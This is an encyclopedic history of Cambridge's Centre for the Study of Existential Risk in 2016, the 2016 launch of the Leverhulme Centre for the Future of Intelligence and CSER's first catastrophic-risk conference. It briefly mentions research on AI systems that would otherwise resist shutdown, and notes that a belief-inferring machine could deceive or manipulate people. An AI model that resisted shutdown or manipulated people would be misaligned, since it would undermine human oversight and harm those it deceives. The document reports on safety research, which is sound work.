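# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2016

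## From the founding in 2012 to a team of eight in August 2016

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies threats to the survival of humanity and its civilisation, and ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. It had no research staff until September 2015, so 2016 was its first full year of research. By August 2016 it had a team of eight, who worked on biological and environmental risks as well as artificial intelligence (AI).

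An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover. The difference matters to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) because of the people who would otherwise have lived later. CSER argues that the end of civilisation would permanently remove the possibility of a good future, and that disregarding future generations, who have no voice in present politics, seems discriminatory.

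CSER's grants used another term, extreme technological risk, for catastrophic risks that arise from new technology, which excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes. The project summary in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes the concern that new technologies may give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm or, in the case of AI, take that power out of human hands altogether. In practice the centre applied the term loosely and also studied climate change and ecological collapse under it.

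### Three founders and one part-time employee

According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price and Tallinn met by chance in 2011, when they shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Price that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price was startled to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry. Back in Cambridge, he spoke to Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had published a book on threats to humanity in 2003. They arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture so that all three could meet, and at that meeting they agreed to set up a centre. Under Rees's influence, it soon covered synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

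According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*, the founders wanted to devote a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation to humanity's long-term survival. Price told Hebden that they had filled the advisory board with eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, "to counter any perception of flakiness".

CSER's website went up in June 2012, and a high-profile launch followed in November. CSER then had no premises or long-term funding. Price sought help from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, and in January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta led the bid, which would have funded a sizeable five-year research programme. It passed the first two rounds,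 and success in the third would have allowed CSER to start hiring a full team in spring 2014. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later reported that the council had ranked the bid highly but rejected it in the final round.

That left private donations. Tallinn gave the seed money. Further gifts came from Matt Wage, who worked in finance and gave to the causes he judged most important, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. The donations paid for lectures, workshops, media work and writing further grant applications, but were not enough to employ researchers.

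Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of this work. He had a doctorate in genome evolution and a management job at FHI, and CSER bought a share of his time. He was its only employee until autumn 2015, and he raised funds, planned research and organised lectures. Cambridge had not simply given CSER money, though he told Hebden that people assumed a university does this for a centre with famous names attached.

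CSER held its first public lecture on 26 February 2014, according to Krakovna's *Organizations focusing on existential risks*. That September it held a meeting on existential risk with German partners, after the German government's scientific attaché approached it. In March 2015 it opened a monthly seminar series with a debate on experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the deaths a pandemic would cause, and estimated an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths for each year that a single laboratory did such work. He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if he were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of one of the H5N1 studies, replied that governments needed the knowledge to decide whether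 to spend millions on preparing for a pandemic that could arise naturally. CSER could arrange such a debate with its one part-time employee, but it had nobody to pursue the question afterwards.

### The grants of 2015

The largest of the grants that changed this came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It funded "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", a project led by Price, from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* gives its value as £1.8 million. It also lists £0.8 million from several sources for "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" and £0.3 million for work on technological risk and the global environment. The three grants total about £2.9 million.

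The Templeton project had an unusual design in which the researchers would start from a preliminary model of everything needed to study and manage such risks, put parts of it into practice, and revise it based on what worked and what failed. The Templeton World Charity Foundation expected the project to produce scientific papers, working practices for reducing risk, and a much larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem. That last aim helps explain much of what CSER did in 2016.

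A separate £1 million grant paid for work on AI policy. CSER announced in July 2015 that it would share the money with FHI (*£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, 2015). The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that funds research on AI safety, made the award with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American donor. Tallinn had ties to both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, whose *$11M AI safety research program launched* names him among the institute's contacts. The award was competitive, though, with nearly 300 applicants and an academic review, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement of the same grant.

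The funder's $1.5 million paid for setting up the Strategic AI Research Centre under Bostrom. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reproduces the case for the centre. Policy for earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after their use, and catastrophic risks had developed in the meantime. Safety strategies for AI that exceeds human ability might take decades to put in place, so they had to be developed before such AI became feasible. The new centre would work out policies that governments and companies could adopt.

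It was designed as a joint centre, but in 2016 most of its visible work came from Oxford. The papers that Kumar lists under the grant are by FHI researchers: Bostrom on openness in AI development, Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on how to interrupt an AI system safely. FHI also hired the centre's policy research fellow, Miles Brundage. In August 2016, CSER had not yet decided whether to hire a postdoc (a fixed-term researcher with a doctorate) for AI strategy and policy.

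In his *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), posted online on 31 August, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that most of CSER's research grants did not allow him to hire for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, and that the centre was badly short of people in all of these. It also had little unrestricted money for opportunities that came up at short notice, such as a timely workshop or a promising doctoral student. He apologised to supporters for having communicated so little over the year and blamed the workload. The grants would cover most of the planned work until mid-2018. Without new money, the centre's funding would stop altogether that September, two years after it had finished assembling its team.

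### Two rounds of hiring

CSER advertised its first research posts on 22 March 2015. Its *New research vacancies at CSER* (2015) offered up to four postdoc positions and named three projects that were ready to start: the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk, with Dasgupta; horizon scanning, with the conservation biologist William Sutherland; and responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday of the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Candidates could also propose projects of their own. Price reasoned that the study of technological risk was still taking shape as a field, and that applicants might see uses for their skills that the founders had not thought of.

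Ó hÉigeartaigh recruited through academic job boards and the networks of CSER's advisers. He also wrote to the leading departments in the most relevant disciplines and to small specialist centres on risk, foresight and security, and asked each contact to suggest others. He estimated that the ten best applicants came in roughly equal parts from people already involved with existential risk, from job boards and departmental emails, and from his outreach to specialist centres. One chain of introductions began with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and led to an Australian centre for biosecurity risk analysis that Ó hÉigeartaigh had never heard of. CSER hired three people: Bonnie Wintle, from that centre; Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google; and Yang Liu, a logician and decision theorist from Columbia University.

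All three were new to existential risk, which pleased Ó hÉigeartaigh. He thought that many of the best people for the field were finishing doctorates elsewhere and had never encountered it, and he wanted concern about these risks to spread through ordinary academic disciplines. Price likewise expected the postdocs to publish mainly in the journals of their home fields and to make their careers there. The drawback was that nobody arrived with work on the subject already in progress.

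In the second round, on 5 October 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised four Templeton posts. One postdoc would examine whether cost-benefit analysis can handle small probabilities of enormous losses, and how to count the interests of future generations. Another would test the idea that the culture of science is ill-suited to managing extreme risks, and ask whether small changes to scientific practice could help. A third would study how to encourage a sense of responsibility among the developers of powerful technologies without discouraging innovation. The fourth post was academic project manager, which Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the centre's worst bottleneck. Applications closed on 12 November. In April 2016 he advertised one more post, in environmental risk, on the Effective Altruism Forum as Sean_o_h.

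Ó hÉigeartaigh's update gives the result as growth from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016. It lists nine people, two of them the centre's directors:

- Shahar Avin: a framework for classifying scenarios of global catastrophe.
- Yang Liu: decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, as it applies to advanced AI.
- Bonnie Wintle: horizon scanning for catastrophic risks.
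- Catherine Rhodes: biological risk and the governance of biotechnology, along with academic project management.
- Julius Weitzdörfer: law, governance and catastrophic risk.
- Simon Beard: population ethics (the ethics of how many people will live, and how well), the interests of future generations, and methods that could replace cost-benefit analysis.
- Adrian Currie: whether the culture of science suits the management of extreme risks.
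- Huw Price, half-time academic director: decision theory with Liu and the culture of science with Currie.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director: responsible development of risky technologies, with Rees.

Tatsuya Amano was due to join them in September to work on environmental risk, and CSER was about to interview for an administrator and a postdoc in biological risk. It was still looking for a project manager ten months after first advertising the job.

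Philosophy features heavily in the list. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed this to the first grants, which leaned towards philosophy and social science because the centre's leaders were established in those fields. He expected later grants to bring in more scientists. The centre planned to begin technical research on AI safety in the coming year, in collaboration with Adrian Weller of Cambridge's machine learning group and with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI centre that had grown out of CSER and was to launch in October.

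### Lectures, workshops and Parliament

While the researchers settled in, CSER used a public lecture series and internal talks to bring in specialists it could not employ. Visitors in the year to August 2016 included Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike on AI, Andy Parker on geoengineering, Jaime Yassif on pandemic preparedness and the biologist John Sulston on biological and resource risks. Within Cambridge, CSER had joint projects or discussions with groups in fields including synthetic biology, food security, machine learning, conservation and international law.

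CSER's main joint event on AI was a workshop in Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* records that it lasted four days and was called "Policies for Responsible AI Development". Kumar notes that researchers there worked on risk classification, international governance and surveillance. The two groups were also preparing a workshop on AI and bad actors for February 2017.

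The August update announced more workshops for the autumn. One, held as planned on 18 October, was about gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. It might one day suppress malarial mosquitoes, but it might also be very hard to reverse. Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, who develops gene drives, opened the workshop. The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Gene Drive Workshop* lists an audience of officials from the UK's environment department, health and safety regulator and defence laboratory, as well as European experts and members of learned societies. They considered whether gene drives need regulation beyond the existing law on genetic modification. The organisers also wanted to discuss what leads people to unsafe practice. The Centre for the Study of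 Existential Risk's *Regulatory, Legal and Ethical Issues in Gene Drive for Non-Human Population Control* suggests commercial competition, running out of money halfway through a project, and fear of public resistance.

In early November CSER and FHI held a horizon scan of biological engineering, an exercise in which experts propose, score and discuss developments that may soon matter. They planned to publish the 15 to 20 developments likely to have the greatest impact. CSER also hosted a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing, the still largely hypothetical construction of materials and devices atom by atom. Eric Drexler of FHI helped lead the workshop, which had not been on the August list. Ó hÉigeartaigh's other autumn plans included a conference on population and ethics with policymakers, meetings on climate risk indicators and on investment and climate change, and a risk workshop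 with a UK government department.

He did not name the department. He was vague throughout about CSER's dealings with governments, mentioning links with "relevant departments" in the UK and first discussions, jointly with FHI, with others at the United Nations.

In 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI. CSER submitted written evidence jointly with FHI, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group with close ties to FHI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists the joint submission for the session of 24 May, at which Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI answered questions.

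Price and Beard each sent their own evidence. Price's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* cited the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, who in the 1960s tried to estimate the economic value of a machine more intelligent than any human. Good took a figure for John Maynard Keynes's worth to the economy, £100 billion, and multiplied it by a million, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be enormously good or enormously bad. Price thought this was still roughly the state of knowledge. Since nobody could say when such machines would arrive, no single government decision could deal with them, so he asked for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term so that the question would not keep being set aside for more urgent matters.

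The committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October. The report cited the joint submission's proposal for a "Warnock-style" commission, like Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. CSER can claim only part of the credit, because the innovation foundation Nesta had called for a machine intelligence commission in February, and Nick Jennings, of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had cited Warnock as a model at the May hearing. The committee wanted its commission to cover recent as well as potential developments, without the long-term remit that Price had asked for. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the government announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the commission.

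## The launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, October 2016

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which grew out of CSER, opened in Cambridge on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking. It studies the near-term and long-term opportunities and dangers of AI, and started with £10 million in funding for ten years. The three grants that funded most of CSER's own research totalled less than a third of that.

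### The grant and the case for a separate centre

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports academic research, funded the centre. It had called for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding". According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (3 December 2015), the winning proposal came from CSER and the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop it. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Price gave CRASSH much of the credit, saying that such an ambitious proposal, spanning four universities and many disciplines, would have been impossible without it.

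The new centre was to work closely with CSER but be independent of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, explained that the safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term would be central to CFI, as it was to CSER's work on AI. CSER concentrated on catastrophic risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while CFI would also study nearer problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about what kinds of intelligence there can be. A day before the launch, the University of Cambridge (2016) called CFI the first centre of its kind to examine both risks and benefits, in the short and the long term.

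Size was probably a reason too, although Ó hÉigeartaigh did not mention it. CSER also worked on pandemics, climate change and ecological collapse, and a £10 million AI programme inside it would have been far larger than its other work.

He particularly valued the length of the grant. CSER's largest award lasted three years, long enough for one postdoc contract. He argued that with ten years of funding, talented people could expect to make lasting careers studying AI's long-term effects. CFI would also try to raise more durable funding.

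### Three spokes and a new director

Price became CFI's academic director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering, became his deputy. Each partner group, or spoke, had a head: Nick Bostrom at Oxford, the roboticist Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and the AI researcher Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford spoke was Bostrom's existing institute, FHI. Bostrom welcomed the grant as a way to expand the institute's research (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015).

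The first task was to find an executive director who could start in October 2016. The post went to Stephen Cave, a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. About ten postdoc positions were to follow across the four universities, but Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most to begin only in April 2017. CFI therefore opened much as CSER had in 2012, with eminent names and few researchers of its own, though unlike CSER it already had its funding.

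### The first projects

At the launch, the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* put the number of projects for the first three years at seven. *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), a report in Nesta's magazine The Long + Short, gave the same figure. But CFI's own records suggest there were nine early projects. Seven are listed in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects*, and two others, Trust and Transparency and Kinds of Intelligence, ran longer.

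The discrepancy may come from how the work was labelled. In 2017 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence divided its work into "projects and research exercises", and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of its early staff, had the title of research exercise leader. If two of the nine were exercises, that would leave seven projects.

Seven of the nine were:

- Kinds of Intelligence, under the philosopher Marta Halina: what intelligence is in machines, humans and other animals, and how to map its possible forms.
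- The Value Alignment Problem, under teams at FHI and at Russell's centre in Berkeley: how to give AI systems goals that lead them to act well by human standards.
- Politics and Democracy, probably under the political theorist David Runciman: whether democratic institutions can manage AI, and who answers for decisions that machines make.
- Science, Value and the Future of Intelligence, probably under the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John: which value judgements the science of intelligence contains, and whether they help or distort it.
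- Policy and Responsible Innovation: how technologists and policymakers can build a culture of safety in the AI industry.
- Horizon-Scanning and Road-Mapping: which breakthroughs may come, and what they would do to society.
- Agents and Persons: whether an AI system could be an agent or a person, with corporations and nations as models of agents that are not human.

Runciman, Alexandrova and John were all project leaders from 2016, and their fields suggest the pairings above.

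The politics project responded to the problem that politicians face election every few years, while the transition to advanced AI might take decades. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Politics and Democracy* raises the possibility that AI needs regulation by experts rather than elected representatives, and the question of how much public confidence would be lost as a result. The more technical alignment project included work at FHI, according to the Leverhulme Centre, on "interruptible" systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down.

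Adrian Weller, the Cambridge machine learning researcher with whom CSER also planned to work, led the Trust and Transparency project, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency with the Leverhulme Centre* divides the project into three strands, one of which is transparency. A neural network learns its task from examples, and nobody writes down the steps by which it reaches an answer. If such a system turns down a loan or recommends a treatment, even its designers may be unable to say why. Weller's project looked for ways to make the reasons understandable.

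Reliability is a separate problem. A system can perform well in training but fail in surroundings unlike those it learned from. One remedy was to adapt formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, so that an AI system could supply proofs of its accuracy. Another was to have the system check whether its environment had changed too much for its answers to be dependable, in which case it could raise an alert and switch to a safer fallback mode.

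The trustworthiness strand concerned an AI system's understanding of what people believe and want. People seem to need this ability to trust and help one another, and it might make machines better partners. But a machine that can infer a person's beliefs is also better able to deceive or manipulate that person, so success in this research could increase the danger.

The project on autonomous weapons dealt with machines that can choose and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Military demand was already a strong incentive to develop advanced AI. Lawyers, ethicists and AI researchers had raised concerns, and experts had discussed the subject informally at the United Nations. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wanted to connect these groups with specialists in international law and the history of arms control. In 2017, a formal group of government experts discussed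 autonomous weapons for the first time under the UN convention on conventional weapons.

As part of the same project, CFI asked a wider legal question about how far anyone should hand over decisions to a machine, particularly when the consequences are serious and irreversible. The law has long dealt with delegating decisions, but always to people, whether as individuals or in institutions.

### Hawking's speech

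Hawking's speech, which the University of Cambridge published in full, was about 400 words long. He began by joking that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so the study of intelligence was a welcome change.

He argued from his belief that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve. It follows, he said, that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence and exceed it.

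The premise implies that computers can match human intelligence. It is only about what brains and computers can achieve, so it does not require a computer to be conscious or to work like a brain. It also does not imply when such a computer might exist or how anyone would build it.

Hawking's premise puts brains and computers on the same level, which gives no reason to expect computers to surpass brains. For that, he also needed the premise that human brains have limits which computers do not share. He left this out, but the university's account of the launch includes the point that machines would be free of biological constraints "such as limited memory and slow biochemical processing speeds".

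With that addition the argument works, at least for speed. A machine that reasoned exactly like a person but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. More speed and memory might not bring deeper insight, though, so to cover insight the argument would need a further premise about how intelligence can improve.

Machines can also exceed people without emulating them first, as Cave told Harry Armstrong (2017) the following March in *AI*, an interview for Nesta's magazine. The first pocket calculator was far better at arithmetic than a person, but did not do it the way a person does. Cave thought that people in the industry talked too much about "human-level" AI when they were building something quite unlike a human. On this view, Hawking's conclusion was right, but he did not need to argue from emulation to reach it. One of Hawking's examples of recent progress,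 a computer's victory at Go, fits Cave's account better than Hawking's own.

Hawking then turned to the benefits. He said nobody could predict what people might do once AI had amplified their minds, but they might repair some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature, and they would surely aim to eradicate disease and poverty. He thought creating AI might matter more than anything civilisation had yet done, but warned that it might also end civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

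Hawking named four dangers: powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great disruption to the economy, and an AI that developed a will of its own in conflict with humanity's. The first three do not depend on AI more intelligent than people, and CFI's broader remit allowed it to study them. The fourth is closer to CSER's concern with catastrophe, but Hawking did not say how a machine would come to have such a will. Cave put the concern more plainly in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub* (Guihaire, 2016), a report for the news agency AFP. He said the task was to ensure that intelligent systems have goals aligned with human values and do not develop in "new, unwelcome directions". A badly chosen goal would be enough to cause that conflict, even if the machine did not rebel.

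Hawking concluded that the rise of powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. I. J. Good had similarly remarked that the value of an ultra-intelligent machine could be positive or negative, a remark Price had quoted to Parliament that year. But Hawking's argument does not support so strong a claim. Economic disruption would be serious but not the worst thing ever to happen, and he gave no reason to rule out a future in which AI does a great deal of both good and harm.

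Hawking had already said in the University of Cambridge's press release of December 2015 that human-level AI was "likely to be" the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. At the launch, he replaced "likely to be" with "will be".

He ended by recalling that in 2014 he "and a few others" had called for more research, and said he was glad someone had listened. He did not name the appeal, but it was probably the article he wrote for the *Independent* that May with Russell, who now led CFI's Berkeley spoke, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

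### Boden's warning and the press

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex and a pioneer of AI research, also spoke at the launch. Like Rees, she sat on CFI's advisory board. She called AI "hugely exciting" and said that it had advanced the sciences of mind and life, and that its applications could help with important social problems and ease many everyday tasks. But she added that it has limitations "which present grave dangers given uncritical use."

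Boden feared that people would trust a machine beyond its abilities, whereas Hawking's fourth danger was a machine powerful enough to oppose people. A program that misreads an unusual scan, for example, does most harm when a doctor accepts its answer without checking. Her concern applied to systems already in use, and addressing it required the sort of work on reliability that Weller was starting.

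Hawking got most of the attention. Cambridge took the headline of its own report from his conclusion, and The Long + Short opened with it and reprinted the whole speech. Guihaire, writing for AFP, mentioned "Terminator" style military droids and the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and warned that AI directly threatened millions of jobs. He also reported Boden saying that AI presents grave dangers if misused. That changed her point, because misuse suggests bad intentions, whereas she had spoken of AI's limitations and of people who fail to allow for them.

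Cave tried to calm fears about AI. He told Guihaire that AI could enhance people rather than replace them, by helping them make better decisions on better evidence. In the interview with Armstrong, he said he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He thought it at least as likely that the public would turn against AI, as it had against genetically modified crops, and lose the benefits. He also worried that people would come to depend on AI and lose their skills, and asked who would still know about medicine if family doctors only typed symptoms into a computer and read out the result.

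### From 2017 to the end of the grant

CFI held its first annual conference, on narratives and trust, in July 2017. Hauert (2017), in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence Conference*, lists Russell, the philosopher Onora O'Neill and the politician Matt Hancock among the speakers. The number of projects also grew, and Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, later put it at ten, including one on the stories people tell about AI.

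The two centres continued to work together. *Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018) set out what researchers would need to catalogue AI systems and compare them with other kinds of intelligence. Its sixteen authors included Cave, Halina, Price and Weller of CFI and Shahar Avin, one of CSER's first three postdocs.

CFI also gained some influence on government. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with bringing AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new national advisory body. The university has an interest in making this claim, but it has support from Cora Govett, an official in the responsible department, who said that Cave had "heavily shaped" the body's early programme.

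Several of the first project leaders finished in March 2020, and by 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had organised its research into five broader programmes. Kinds of Intelligence kept its original name. Weller directed a programme on trust and society that continued his earlier subject. The other three covered narratives and justice, innovation and practice, and the long-term development of AI. CFI ran the last of these, AI: Futures and Responsibility, with CSER, so extreme risk, the concern from which CFI had grown, remained part of its work.

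By 2026 Cave had become academic director, and Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, had taken over as executive director, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now includes both CFI and CSER. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reports that Henry Shevlin, an associate director of CFI, was to join the company in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness and other questions. Shevlin had come to Cambridge in 2017 and worked as a postdoc on Kinds of Intelligence, so at least one early recruit had found the lasting career that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the grant would make possible.

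The ten years of Leverhulme money, counted from the launch, ran out in October 2026. CFI had raised other funds by then. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a project on measuring the abilities of AI systems from 2021 to 2023, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Lucy Cheke*, and the University of Cambridge announced a grant of nearly two million euros for work on how AI can undermine human values. These grants were for particular pieces of research. University teaching posts can be more permanent, and by 2026 CFI had at least one, an assistant professorship in law and AI, which the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists under Christoph Winter.

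## The first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, December 2016

CSER held its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016, under the title "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?" The Templeton grant and a supplementary grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for it.

CRASSH's announcement used Jaan Tallinn's phrase "xrisk ecosystem" for the people, inside and outside universities, who shared an interest in the serious hazards of powerful new technologies. Their number had grown quickly in five years, and CSER wanted to bring them together to ask where they should direct their efforts over the rest of the decade and beyond. An outline from Cambridge Global Food Security, another research centre at the university, describes the aim as bringing together several distinct communities that still had much to learn from one another. This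 description fits the speakers better, because CSER lists a reinsurance executive, a climate physicist, a conservation scientist and the secretary general of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences, who had made their careers in other fields.

Each day had its own theme: AI, environmental systems (biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks), and bioengineering. The organisers put the same three questions to each:

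- What is the best current understanding of the risks and of ways to reduce them?
- What can be learned from how academia, industry and government have dealt with them so far?
- What should the people working on them do next?

The second day also had sessions for papers by graduate students and early- and mid-career researchers. Applicants had to submit abstracts by 18 October and would hear back by the end of the month, which left those accepted about six weeks to prepare.

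### Lessons from government and insurance

Claire Craig, director of science policy at the Royal Society, gave a keynote that CSER's *Videos from our 2016 Conference now online* (2017) lists as "Extreme risk management in the policy environment". She later turned it into an essay, drawing on about fifteen years in British central government. Craig argued that policymakers will first see an extreme risk through their experience of ordinary ones, so the methods they use for civil emergencies are a useful place to start. Those emergencies had shown the danger of groupthink and of leaving the discussion to a single discipline. She recommended using pictures and stories about possible futures when a risk is hard to describe or imagine. She also wanted officials to weigh the risk of doing nothing as well as the risk of acting.

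In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh highlight her point that politicians worry about having failed to act, while scientists worry about reporting a finding that turns out not to be robust. This difference is especially awkward for existential risks, because conclusive evidence might arrive only when it is too late to act.

Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson spoke about reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. Barnes (2017), in *What can x-risk learn from established fields?*, summarises his talk from notes, warning that some may be wrong. According to Douglas, people once thought it impossible to model catastrophes quantitatively, but in the 1990s such models revived a struggling industry. Prices now follow the models closely. When modellers revised their estimate of how quickly hurricanes lose energy over the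 American coast, prices soon changed. Disasters in 2011 were very costly, but prices stayed the same because the losses were within the range the models had predicted.

Barnes saw a use for this in research policy. If a laboratory had to insure itself against a dangerous accident, it would have a financial reason to choose safer experiments. Marc Lipsitch's estimate of expected deaths from work on bird flu, which he had presented at CSER in 2015, is the kind of figure an insurer would need. But existential catastrophes, unlike hurricanes, are too rare for modellers to test their predictions, and no insurer would survive to pay the largest claims, so the method suits accidents that are severe but limited.

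### AI safety, salmon and future generations

Barnes writes that in about 2011 a person could be labelled a crackpot for talking about AI safety, but by 2016 leading AI researchers openly supported it. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute attributed the change partly to the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which had brought the key people together in a relaxed setting. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not who said it, so they could voice concerns they would not raise in public. She also credited a concrete research agenda that tied safety to technical problems in mainstream AI.

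Krakovna was judging her own organisation's work, and rapid progress in AI over the same years may have changed opinion as much as that work did. She recommended that organisations try different tactics in the hope that at least one would succeed, that they keep talking informally to individual researchers, and that safety researchers present their work at the main machine learning conferences. The connection between near-term and long-term problems helped draw attention to AI safety but also caused confusion about which issues mattered most.

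Communication was a recurring subject on the environmental day too. One speaker on biodiversity cited a study in *Nature Climate Change* on how groups cooperate to avoid a tipping point, a level of damage beyond which a system changes abruptly. In the study, uncertainty about where the tipping point lay harmed cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad the result would be. This may be because people who know the threshold can see that falling short will bring disaster, while those who don't can each hope that a little less effort will be enough.

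Barnes concluded that advocates should present clear thresholds, even "completely artificial" ones. This is doubtful advice for scientists, because following it would mean making the mistake that Craig said they fear, and people who discovered that a threshold was invented might stop believing the real ones.

In a lecture on conservation, the speaker, probably Peter Kareiva of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how good research can fail to guide action. After $250 million of research into the decline of salmon in the Snake River, in the north-western United States, scientists had found that removing dams would not be enough to save the salmon. But dams had caught the public's attention, so publicity and investment focused entirely on them.

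Two student groups, the Wilberforce Society and Future of Sentience, contributed a paper on giving future generations a voice in politics. They compared institutions that various countries had set up for this purpose and found that powerful ones tended to be abolished after the next election, while more modest ones lasted longer. The research probably led to the article that Jones, O'Brien and Ryan published in 2018. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the three recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations and launched one in January 2018. Such groups have no formal powers, so the choice was in line with the student paper's finding that modest institutions last longer. The group is the clearest practical result of any paper connected with the conference.

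### Who decides what is dangerous?

The last day dealt with bioengineering, particularly dual-use research, which has benefits but could also be misused to do harm. Jo Husbands of the US National Academies spoke about efforts to reduce the danger. In the article that followed, she argued for treating these efforts as part of responsible science. She wrote that scientists already accept a duty to avoid plagiarism, and in many cases should accept a similar duty to consider how others might misuse their results. She thought an appeal to responsibility would work better than new requirements, especially with scientists new to the subject, because it makes them "part of the solution, not part of the problem".

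Her approach relies on goodwill, which may not be enough when one careless laboratory could start a pandemic. It also leaves open which research should cause concern and who should decide. Sam Weiss Evans, who studied science and security at Harvard, addressed that question the same day in *Words Of Caution On Making Objects Of Security Concern*. Six days later he submitted a paper on the subject to a committee of the National Academies.

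In *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences*, Evans (2017) examined the American category of "dual use research of concern". The category covers life science research that could foreseeably be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The government's biosecurity advisers had acknowledged that virtually all life science research might be misused, so officials selected a small part of it for oversight, largely by listing particular microbes and types of experiment.

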